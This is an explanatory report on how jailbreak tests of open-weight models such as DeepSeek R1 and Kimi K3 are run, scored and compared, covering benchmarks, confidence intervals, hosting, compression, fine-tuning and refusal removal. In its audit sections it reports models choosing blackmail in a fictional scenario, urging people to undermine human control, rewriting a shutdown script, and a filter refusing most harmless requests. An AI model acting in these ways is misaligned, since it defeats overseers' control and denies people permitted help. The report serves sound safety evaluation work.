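Asking how serious each jailbreak is might be more useful than comparing success rates. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading AI companies, proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the proposal to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. Using these grades, two teams could compare the jailbreaks they had found,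 as long as they agreed on how to apply them.

### Shared tests

Attack success rates would be easier to compare if everyone ran the same benchmark, a fixed test meant for comparing models, but this was rare in late 2024. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and testers had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024. HELM Safety ran five benchmarks on 24 models. It covered risks including violence, fraud, discrimination and harassment, and mostly tested ordinary refusals rather than jailbreaks.

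MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes standard tests for AI, has tried to build a shared benchmark for jailbreaks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, describe a draft with contributors from Google, Nvidia, Qualcomm and many universities. The tester first sends a fixed list of hazardous requests directly, then sends them again with publicly known jailbreaks. The same judge scores both rounds. The headline figure is the Resilience Gap:

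Resilience Gap = safe rate without jailbreaks − safe rate with jailbreaks

If a model gives safe answers to 95% of direct requests and 75% of jailbreaks, the gap between the two rates is 20 points. Measuring this gap is an improvement on tests like Cisco's of R1, which had no direct requests to compare with. But the gap can mislead when it is reported alone. A model that gives safe answers to 60% of direct requests and 55% of jailbreaks has a gap of only 5 points, although it is less safe on both.

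The draft also covers only single messages in English in its text version, and its requests come from a practice set that developers can use while building their models. MLCommons tuned the judge in its original safety test to avoid passing harmful answers as safe, which usually causes more false alarms. The jailbreak draft uses a modified version of that judge, and MLCommons says the judge's error rates are not yet good enough for high-stakes decisions.

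MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives results for 39 systems, none of which earned more than "Good", the middle of five grades, for resisting jailbreaks. The results are anonymous, so a buyer cannot look up how Llama or Qwen did. Goel and colleagues explain that MLCommons never names models while a benchmark is in development.

Version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark was due in the first quarter of 2026, but in June MLCommons still listed the benchmark as a draft at version 0.5. In February, MLCommons (2026) had instead published version 0.7, which it said was "not a Benchmark release". Version 0.7 is a system for sorting single-message jailbreaks by how they work, with each attack in only one category. This should let testers draw evenly from every category instead of using whatever attacks they have to hand. MLCommons also advises checking the judge separately for each family of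 attacks, since a judge that does well on average can still do badly on one family. Nguyen and colleagues' translation attack exposed this kind of failure.

Individual organisations have moved faster. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs its own benchmarks on each new release and publishes the results, naming each model. By December 2026 it had tested 54 models on requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It states that its figures give the chance of a break within one attempt. Like Cisco, it keeps its requests private, so outsiders cannot check them as Chouldechova and colleagues checked Chu's list.

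Artificial Analysis launched its index in December with 56 models and a list of risks it drew up with Nvidia and Microsoft. Cisco and about two dozen other organisations supported the work. This broad support might help the index become a common reference, but Nvidia and Microsoft release open-weight models themselves, so they have an interest in what such a test includes.

None of these tests has become standard, and results from different tests still cannot be compared. A single shared test lets models be compared under the same rules, but Chouldechova and colleagues warn that standardising the procedure is not enough, because a judge may make different mistakes on different models. A shared benchmark therefore needs published error rates for its judge, broken down by model and by attack.

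Cisco has suggested that testers disclose more rather than all run the same test. Conley and Chang want every model release to include success rates for each family of attack. They also want a person to review any model whose success rates under two kinds of test, such as single-turn and multi-turn, differ by more than 15 percentage points. The breakdown by attack would be useful, but the 15-point rule would flag nearly every model. In Cisco's own comparison of eight open-weight models, the gap exceeded 15 points for all but Gemma, the smallest model.

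### A checklist for published comparisons

Readers can use these questions to check a claim that one model is safer than another. If the source leaves several of them unanswered, it is better to treat each attack success rate as a result of its own test than to compare the two.

- Does the claim concern the model's trained refusals, or a whole service with its filters?
- Did every model face the same requests? Are there examples to read, and would a sensible model refuse them?
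- Did every model face the same attacks, with the same number of attempts or messages?
- Does the percentage count attempts, requests, conversations or attackers?
- Did the tester also send the requests directly, as many times as the jailbreaks?
- Did the same judge score every model, and does it look for harmful content or only for missing refusals?
- Has anyone checked the judge against human verdicts, separately for each model and attack?

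## How much can a small, fast test prove?

Cisco tested R1 on 50 of HarmBench's 400 requests and found a jailbreak for every one. Another random draw of 50 might have given a slightly lower success rate. A confidence interval describes this uncertainty by giving the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. People who test AI models seldom publish one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

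### Fifty out of fifty

In Cisco's test of R1, the true rate *p* is the share of all 400 requests for which the program would have found a jailbreak. The chance that 50 randomly drawn requests would all succeed is roughly *p*⁵⁰, which would be 61% if *p* were 99% but only 0.5% if *p* were 90%.

A 95% interval leaves out any true rate so low that a result this high would occur less than 2.5% of the time. It also leaves out any rate so high that a result this low would be equally rare. The lower limit for R1 is therefore the rate at which

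*p*⁵⁰ = 0.025

which gives *p* ≈ 0.93. The upper limit is 100%, because a program that always succeeds would certainly succeed 50 times out of 50.

For Llama 3.1, the program succeeded on 48 requests. The lower limit is the rate at which 48, 49 or 50 successes would together have a 2.5% chance:

1,225 × *p*⁴⁸(1 − *p*)² + 50 × *p*⁴⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵⁰ = 0.025

There are 1,225 ways to choose which two requests the model resisted. Solving for the lower limit gives about 86%, and the same reasoning in the other direction gives an upper limit of 99.5%.

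| Model | Requests with a successful jailbreak | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 of 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 of 50 | 86% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 43 of 50 | 73% to 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 50 | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | 13 of 50 | 15% to 40% |

The usual textbook formula for an interval doesn't work for results like these. It adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is now the measured rate and *n* the number of requests. For R1 this margin is zero, which would mean that 50 requests left no uncertainty. For Llama the interval runs from 91% to 101%, although a rate can't exceed 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried the formula on simulated tests and found that it usually understates the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. They recommend two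 other methods, which give nearly the same range for R1 as the exact calculation above.

Two models can be compared by looking only at the requests on which they differed. Cisco appears to have used the same 50 requests for every model. R1 and Llama differed on two, and R1 failed both. If the models were equally vulnerable, each difference would be like a coin toss, and two tosses land the same way half the time, so this gap is no evidence that R1 is worse than Llama. R1 and o1-preview differed on 37 requests, and R1 failed all 37. If those two models were equally vulnerable, the chance of every difference going the same way would be far below one in a billion.

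The test gives evidence of a difference between GPT-4o and R1, even though their intervals overlap slightly. The two models differed on seven requests, all in GPT-4o's favour, and seven coin tosses all land the same way only 1.6% of the time. Arawjo warns against judging whether models differ by checking if their error bars overlap.

Showing a difference between R1 and Llama would have taken a larger test. If Llama had kept resisting 4% of requests while R1 resisted none, 150 requests would have produced six differences. If the two models were equally likely to resist, the chance of all six differences going the same way would be about 3%.

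A large test can include categories too small to measure precisely. Chang and colleagues sent each model 1,024 single messages, enough to estimate its overall success rate to within about two percentage points. But only 21 of those messages used what Cisco calls complex jailbreaks, and a success rate near 50% on 21 messages could be off by about 20 points either way. Arawjo's own software doesn't report statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would rule out the separate area scores in the Ubicloud study.

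These intervals account only for chance in which prompts were sampled, not for a judge's mistakes or types of harmful request that HarmBench leaves out. Cisco's sample covered six of HarmBench's seven categories, so it gives no direct evidence about the seventh.

### When nothing goes wrong

Sometimes a test finds no harmful answers, as when FAR.AI sent direct requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a result proves. Kaur works for the research arm of APIsec, a security company, but the calculation is simple enough for readers to check.

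Kaur's main example is a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)⁵²⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A tester with a clean result can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate on such prompts is below 0.57%. (The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of prompts.)

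Whether that is good enough depends on the harm. A business may not mind if its chatbot is rude once in 200 attempts, but help with a biological weapon at the same rate would be alarming. Kaur therefore asks how well a clean result separates a riskier model from one that fails half as often. The answer is the ratio of the chances that each would produce it:

[(1 − *p*/2) / (1 − *p*)]⁵²⁰

If someone thought at first that the two possibilities were equally likely, this ratio gives the new odds in favour of the safer one.

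| Riskier model's rate of harmful answers | Chance that it gives none in 520 prompts | Odds for the safer model after a clean result | Prompts needed for odds of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 14 to 1 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 1.3 to 1 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1.03 to 1 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.003 to 1 | 460,514 |

A test of this size is quite informative about failures that happen one time in a hundred but nearly useless for those that happen one time in ten thousand. Kaur concludes that no affordable list of prompts can show that a model is safe when it comes to the rarest harms, and that developers should look for other kinds of evidence.

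Kaur also finds that if the riskier model fails 1 time in 100, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. This is correct but easy to misread, because one harmful answer in 520 would also favour the safer model, which would be expected to produce two or three, while the riskier model would produce about five. When failures are rarer than about 1 in 750, a single harmful answer is more informative than a clean result.

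Real tests are usually weaker than the table suggests. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so 520 of them may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent prompts. In one of Kaur's examples, with ten similar prompts per template and a modest correlation between them, the effective number falls by almost half. The harm rates are also assumptions, since nobody has measured them well. And a clean result on one kind of request puts no upper limit on the failure rate for another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, had a clean record on direct requests but not on jailbreaks.

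### Attacks that work on every model

Kaur's formula also covers attackers who adapt. Suppose an attack would succeed against an unsafe model with probability *q*₁ and against an acceptably safe one with probability *q*₀. If the attack fails, the evidence for safety is

log₂[(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)] bits

where each bit doubles the odds that the model is safe. With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, failure is nine times as likely against the safe model (90% compared with 10%), so one failed attack gives log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

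If the attack succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, the ratio is 1 and a failed attack gives zero bits of evidence about which kind the model is. The attacker was just unlucky. An attack success rate measures only how often the attack worked, so it cannot distinguish these two cases.

The same reasoning applies when an attack succeeds. By Cisco's figures, a single attack is almost four times as likely to succeed against a model like R1 as against one like o1-preview, but only slightly more likely than against one like Llama. A firm that runs only its best attack on only the newest model will get an impressive percentage but learn little about whether the model is unusual.

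Kaur's values of 0.9 and 0.1 are illustrations. To measure them, a tester would need to run the attack on one model known to be unsafe and one known to be acceptable. Few laboratories publish such a check. Testers also need to count trials correctly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. By that rule, Cisco ran 50 trials on each model, however many messages its program sent.

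### Three claims a test might support

People may cite a quick test as evidence that a model can fail, that it fails often, or that it is worse than another model.

To show that a model can fail, a tester needs one harmful answer that someone else can reproduce on the same version. The number of requests does not matter, but somebody should check that the answer really is harmful. Quick tests are best suited to showing this kind of failure. For example, Struppek and colleagues report that FAR.AI found a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 posted on social media, and that it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. That single result showed that DeepSeek had not fixed a publicly known weakness. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out that one success does not show how consistently an attack works or how much effort it takes.

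To show that a model often fails, a test needs a random sample from a stated list of requests, a description of the attack, a judge with a known error rate, and a confidence interval. Cisco's test has most of these, and it supports the claim that a good automated attack can get R1 to answer at least 93% of HarmBench's requests. It doesn't measure how often R1 gives harmful answers to the public, since ordinary users do not run jailbreaking programs.

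To show that one model is worse than another, a tester must run the same test on both, with enough prompts to detect the gap between them. Fifty prompts were more than enough to separate R1 from o1-preview, but small gaps between fairly safe models are much harder to detect. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, Kaur calculates that a tester would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With HarmBench's 400 prompts, the chance is 19%.

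Rankings add a further problem because they involve many comparisons. Ranking twenty models means comparing 190 pairs. Even if all twenty were equally safe, about nine or ten pairs would differ enough by chance to pass the usual 5% standard. A ranking should therefore group models whose scores are not reliably different, as Arawjo's software does, instead of giving each its own place.

### Can anyone repeat the test?

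Cisco said it set the temperature to 0 to make its R1 results reproducible. But to repeat the test exactly, other researchers would also need the 50 requests and the attack messages. Cisco's post included neither of these, nor R1's answers, and one reader asked in the comments for detailed procedures. Cisco could have listed which 50 HarmBench requests it used, and the verdict on each, without helping an attacker, though there are good reasons to keep successful jailbreaks private.

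Setting the temperature to 0 also doesn't guarantee the same result every time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests directly to four open-weight models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. A judge sorted the answers into refusals, partial help and full compliance. At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of the requests, depending on the model, did not get the same verdict in all five runs. Larsen thinks tiny rounding differences in graphics chips changed some answers, and the judge was sometimes inconsistent too. Across four temperatures, the share of requests with inconsistent verdicts rose to between 18% and 28%.

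In a test with 50 requests, 5% to 12% is about three to six requests, more than the two that separated R1 from Llama. Larsen's models were much smaller than Cisco's and faced no jailbreaks, so the figures may not apply to Cisco's test. Still, a gap of two requests could easily disappear in a second run, even with the same requests and settings.

Verdicts were least stable for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. With Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of these requests got the same verdict fewer than 16 times in 20. They make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could add a lot of noise to a small sample. Larsen recommends collecting one answer per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at high ones.

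Chang and colleagues were more cautious about their 2025 comparison than Cisco had been about R1. They warned that a second run might give different results because the attacks, the judge and the test environment can all vary. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests, because the prompts are private and the tests ran on a Cisco product. For future work, Chang and colleagues suggest sending each prompt three or five times and using at least 4,096 prompts instead of 1,024, which would halve the width of the confidence intervals.

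Arrieta and colleagues set a better example by publishing their 1,260 prompts, the models' answers and the program that generated the prompts. Anyone who doubts the 12% figure for R1's 70-billion-parameter version can judge the answers again, or run the same prompts on another model.

### What later tests found

Other testers soon agreed that R1 was easy to jailbreak, including the security firm Adversa AI, which found it extremely susceptible, according to Gizmodo. In September 2025, CAISI ran a fuller government test, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It used downloaded weights for the DeepSeek models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so other groups can at least test the same files.

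CAISI found that R1-0528, an update of R1, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, which suggests that the original R1 did no better. These results support Cisco's finding that a good attack nearly always worked on R1.

Cisco's comparison with American models held up less well. The American models CAISI tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, complied with 8% of requests, far below even o1-preview's rate in Cisco's test. CAISI used newer models and a different test, so the drop does not measure how much American companies had improved. But a buyer still relying on Cisco's chart that autumn would have had a poor idea of the models available.

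*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from an evaluation project at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, found in the same month that 38 of 96 jailbreak prompts (39.6%) succeeded against R1-0528, compared with 94% in CAISI's test. The 95% interval for the FlagEval result runs from about 30% to 50%, so chance cannot explain the difference. The two teams used different requests and jailbreaks, and a larger sample in either test would not have made the results agree.

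The Beijing test also found almost no difference between updated versions of R1 and V3 on direct requests, with R1 giving harmful answers to 36 of 120 and V3 to 37. Under jailbreaks, the updated V3 did much worse, failing on 64 of 96. These results differ from those of Marjanović and colleagues, who had earlier found R1 less safe than V3 on direct requests. DeepSeek may have changed the models' safety training between versions, or the earlier result may have depended on the choice of requests.

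### Publishing early

The main argument for fast testing is that people start using models before slower evaluations are finished. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. CAISI published its evaluation at the end of that period, eight months after R1's release, when many businesses had already chosen a model. A business deciding in February had only the quick tests. Those showed that it should not rely on R1's refusals alone, but they did not justify choosing Llama 3.1 over R1 on safety grounds.

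Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so early warnings are more useful. *Illusory Safety* (2025), a FAR.AI study, argues that society should agree on an acceptable level of risk before future models cross it. Quick tests can give some idea of how well current safeguards work while there is still time to agree on that level.

Haste also produces mistakes, some of them in press coverage. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* attributed GPT-4o's 86% figure to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist. Fortune (2025) described Cisco's 50 requests as common jailbreak prompts, but they were plain harmful requests that a program then tried to disguise.

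Most of the weaknesses in Cisco's test had little to do with speed. At the price Cisco paid per request, running all 400 HarmBench prompts instead of 50 would have cost less than $400 and eliminated sampling error with respect to that benchmark. Sharing data need not take long either. Arrieta and colleagues began running their prompts on DeepSeek's model on 28 January 2025 and published their results and data within days. They called the results preliminary and said a larger study was under way.

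Official guidance offers testers limited help with these choices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 request for comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests as "only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover red-team testing.

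## What does a result say about a model that anyone can host or change?

A test result applies to the copy of the model that the tester used. Open weights spread quickly, and one model name soon covers several kinds of copy that can behave differently.

| What people run | Who controls it | What can change the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| The releaser's own service | The releaser | Filters, a standing system prompt, later updates |
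| The same weights on another company's servers | The hosting company | Different filters or none, other settings, compression |
| A compressed copy on a private machine | The user | Rounded weights, no filter |
| A modified version | Whoever modified it | Weaker, missing or sometimes stronger refusals |

Many companies host the same models. Li, He and colleagues studied 29 hosting companies in late 2025 and found that 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026). They say that hosts differ in safety filters, compression and the length of text a model can read, among other things. These differences are a reason to expect attack success rates to vary by host, but the researchers measured price and speed, not refusals, so their study doesn't show how much the rates vary. Testers should record the host, and also the date, because a hosted model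 can change over time.

### Kimi K3 in two configurations

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Two weeks later the auditing group Anzen Research released *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), which tested the model in two configurations. The first was Moonshot's own service, with its filter active and the model's reasoning switched on. The second was the official weights on Together AI's servers, with no filter and with reasoning off.

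| What Agarwal measured | Moonshot, filter on, reasoning on | Together AI, no filter, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |
| Unsafe requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Runs with blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the judge |
| Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Honesty score (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.51 |

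The refusal figures for Moonshot's service mostly measure its filter rather than K3 itself. Agarwal found that the service returned empty answers to most of the harmless requests, which suggests that those requests never reached the model. A tester who counted every empty answer as a refusal would conclude that K3 was very safe but almost useless. Without the filter, K3 refused most unsafe requests and few harmless ones.

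The other gaps are harder to explain because the host, the filter and the reasoning mode all changed together. Reasoning alone can matter a lot, as Conley and Chang found with Grok. Running the model on Together AI with reasoning switched on would have helped separate these causes. Comparing those results with the existing Together AI results would have shown the effect of reasoning, and comparing them with Moonshot's would have shown the combined effect of the filter and the host.

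K3 also often wrote that it was being tested. Agarwal read 100 transcripts by hand and found such a statement in every one. Without the filter, K3 mentioned the test in 91% of the blackmail runs and still chose blackmail in about a quarter. Because K3 mentioned the test so often, the blackmail rates are a poor guide to what it would do in a real office.

The audit reports only one jailbreak score for K3, 0.048, which is close to GPT-4o's 0.053 (lower is safer). It therefore does not show how much the configuration affects jailbreak resistance.

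### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, came closer to isolating the effect of the safeguards around a model. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports tests of the August version of DeepSeek's model through an API, with and without additional guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed the fee in advance, but had no part in designing the tests or approving the findings.

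One test examined whether the model would interfere with a script meant to shut it down. The model rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI does not present these figures as shares of all runs, so the rates across all runs could be lower. It also advises caution because the model often showed signs of recognising that this was a test.

Guardrails can block an action without reducing how often the model attempts it. The 40% figure is therefore more relevant to someone who downloads the weights. DeepSeek itself has published separate results for R1 with and without its filter, and a filter had already complicated the comparison between R1 and o3-mini.

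The guardrails also helped against jailbreaks. Attacks that adapted to the model's answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Adding guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. With guardrails, the model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the test. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) presented the findings as a concern for businesses that prefer to host models themselves. These businesses could add their own filters but would need to test them, because Concordia AI's figures apply only to the guardrails it tested.

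### Compressed copies

People often run compressed copies of a model to save memory. The usual method, quantization, rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. A 4-bit copy allows sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the space of the original. The people who make these copies usually check that the answers are still good, but they don't always check that the model still refuses harmful requests.

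In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined whether checking answer quality is enough to show that a quantized model is still safe. He tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, quality stayed about the same or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, so a company that checked only quality could have approved all nine. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B. Other formats did little damage, and in one of them no model's refusal rate changed by more than three points.

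Compression can also make a model refuse more. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) sent 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama 3.2 3B and to a 4-bit copy. The original complied with 45.0% and the copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it was not better at recognising harm. Kadadekar had earlier tested the same model in two other 4-bit formats, which refused direct requests 21 to 23 points less often than the original. Compression therefore made this model look safer or less safe depending on the format and the test.

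Rounding shifts every weight slightly, so Kaya also tested whether any shift of that size would have the same effect. He shuffled the rounding errors among the weights, which kept their overall size but destroyed their pattern. The shuffled versions changed the compliance rate by a few points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. When he reversed the direction of the real errors, the effect reversed too, and when he enlarged them, it grew roughly in proportion. The change therefore depended on the exact pattern of rounding. That pattern differs between compression programs, so a rule such as "4-bit copies are less safe" does not work, and Kaya recommends comparing each copy with its original.

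Comparing a copy with the original model takes many requests. In one test, Kaya found that even 8-bit copies, which barely differ from the originals, received a different verdict on 3% to 10% of individual requests, although the overall rates did not clearly change. Someone who compared only a handful of answers could easily mistake these differences for a loss of safety.

### Modified versions

People also fine-tune open-weight models, which means training them further for particular jobs, and this produces more versions than any tester can check. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports that four small models, including a distilled version of R1, had about 2,700 labelled derivatives on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models.

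Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken refusals, much as reasoning training did in R1's distilled models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) note that most well-meaning developers probably do not know this. They also found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup caused surprisingly large shifts in the safety results. A company that fine-tunes a model therefore cannot rely on tests of the original or of someone else's fine-tuned version. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add that standard evaluations often miss this kind of damage.

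### Do jailbreak rates matter if people can remove the refusals?

Someone with a model's weights can remove most of its trained refusals. Some researchers therefore argue that jailbreak rates mean little for open-weight models, because an attacker with a private copy doesn't need to trick the model into answering. One model may resist 90% of jailbreaks and another 10%, but both will answer nearly everything once someone has removed their refusals.

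On this view, testers should study modified models instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider what it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary tests, which send a model messages and read its answers, give only a lower bound on worst-case harm, because an attacker who alters the weights may get more out of the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes and reported that the modified models did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

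The argument is sound for a determined attacker with a private copy, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. Businesses that build on a model inherit its weaknesses, including its vulnerability to jailbreaks. Customers who talk to a shop's chatbot, like people who use the model through a hosting company, cannot edit the weights, so a jailbreak is their main way to get past the model's refusals.

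It is hard to say what share of use involves models with their refusals removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or less than 2%. This is only weak evidence that most people run models with their refusals intact, because it counts models, not users. The modified models averaged 15,461 downloads each, about 179 million in total. But one person can download a model many times, and we can't calculate a share of use from these figures without a matching total for ordinary models.

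The difficulty of removing a model's refusals offers less protection than it seems to, because only one team has to do it. Tse and colleagues explain that a skilled team can publish a model with its refusals removed, which ordinary users can then download and run. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies, many of which can run on consumer hardware.

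Size is a more serious obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. In 10a Labs' count, 41% of the entries were models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run easily on laptops and ordinary graphics cards.

A jailbreak rate is useful to a business that plans to offer an unmodified model to the public. It also gives some idea of what a casual user could get from the model. For a government worried about a capable group with its own servers, the more important question is what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals.

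### Why a weakness lasts

Whoever releases a model can fix their own service, but not the copies that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face and similar sites can delete a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to many casual users. A motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere.

The stripped models show how hard a recall would be. They had been repackaged an average of 2.4 times each, often by people with no connection to the models' makers. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account responsible for 11% of the compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but the other copies did not depend on that account.

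Businesses may also keep using an old version when a better one is available. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together still received about 32% of the requests to the 16 model families they compared in late 2025, more than the newer V3.2. They suggest that businesses have reasons not to switch once they have tested a model and built their software around it. A weakness that testers found in R1 in January 2025 could therefore still affect customers at the end of the year, even if DeepSeek had fixed it in a later model. A new release also doesn't always fix a known weakness. Struppek and colleagues showed that an old jailbreak worked unchanged on V4-Pro.

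### What a release adds to existing risks

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. If a new model helps a criminal no more than an older downloadable model does, its marginal risk is small, even if it is easy to jailbreak.

A refusal test records whether a model answers, not how much the answer helps, so it does not measure marginal risk. Suppose a small, weak model answers every harmful request, while a very capable one refuses 95% of them. The weak model has a far higher attack success rate, but releasing it adds almost no danger if its answers contain only what an ordinary web search would find. The capable model could add a great deal of danger once someone removes its refusals. To measure marginal risk, testers would have to give people or AI agents the same harmful task with and without the new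 model, in a safe setting, and compare how far they got. Tse and colleagues say that most current evaluations do not compare models systematically with existing tools. Mazeika and colleagues took a small step in this direction by running Google searches on older lists of requests.

Concordia AI's assessment shows why tests of both dangerous capabilities and resistance to jailbreaks are needed. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas it studied. An attacker who wants the most capable tool would probably choose another model, so the release may have added little to the risk from such people. But the model is weak at resisting jailbreaks, which is still a problem for a business that installs it without guardrails.

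DeepSeek now uses a form of marginal risk to decide what to release. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy of 3 December under which the company approves a model's online service and its weights separately. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones in four areas, including cyberattacks and biological hazards. A model weaker than the best downloadable one in an area can be released under standard procedures. Stronger models need more checks, including tests without the filters that protect DeepSeek's own service. As ChinaTechNews describes them, these tests leave the model's trained refusals in place, so they could still underestimate what a modified copy would do.

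Comparing each release with existing models has a further drawback, because every release raises the standard for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up even if each one looks acceptable. If ten releases in a row each raised the total risk by 5%, the result would be

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

or 63% more risk than at the start. DeepSeek's policy also sets "red lines" for its stronger models, which could stop this gradual rise. But the company relies on expert judgment to decide when a model is too close to a red line, and has set no fixed numerical limits.

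## How do outside results compare with the releasers' own?

Companies that release open-weight models also test them, and some publish the results in a technical paper or a model card, a document describing a model and its limits. When a company's figures look much better than an outsider's, it is more often because the two measured different things than because the company is wrong. DeepSeek's figures for R1 are especially useful for comparison because the company tested the model with and without its filter.

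### DeepSeek's figures for R1

DeepSeek released its first paper on R1 with the model in January 2025. Its detailed safety report came later, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the paper that Nature published on 17 September, more than seven months after Cisco's test. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's team added details about the model's safety in response to peer reviewers' comments. At least some of the comparisons were made after the release, since DeepSeek took scores from Stanford's HELM website in April 2025.

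DeepSeek wrote its own test for the report. It divided harmful content into 28 subjects under four headings: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethics. For each subject, its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese and translated them into English, which made 1,120 questions. GPT-4o classified each answer as unsafe, as a refusal, or as a safe answer that engaged with the question and pointed out the risk. DeepSeek checked a sample by hand and agreed with GPT-4o more than 95% of the time.

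For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek collected 2,232 templates and combined them at random with the same questions. It ran R1 and V3 with and without the filter that protects its own service. The filter checks each user message against a list of sensitive terms. If a message contains one, the filter sends the exchange to V3, which reviews it against a set of safety rules. The system can then withdraw the answer.

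| Model | Unsafe, ordinary questions | Refused, ordinary questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 without filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
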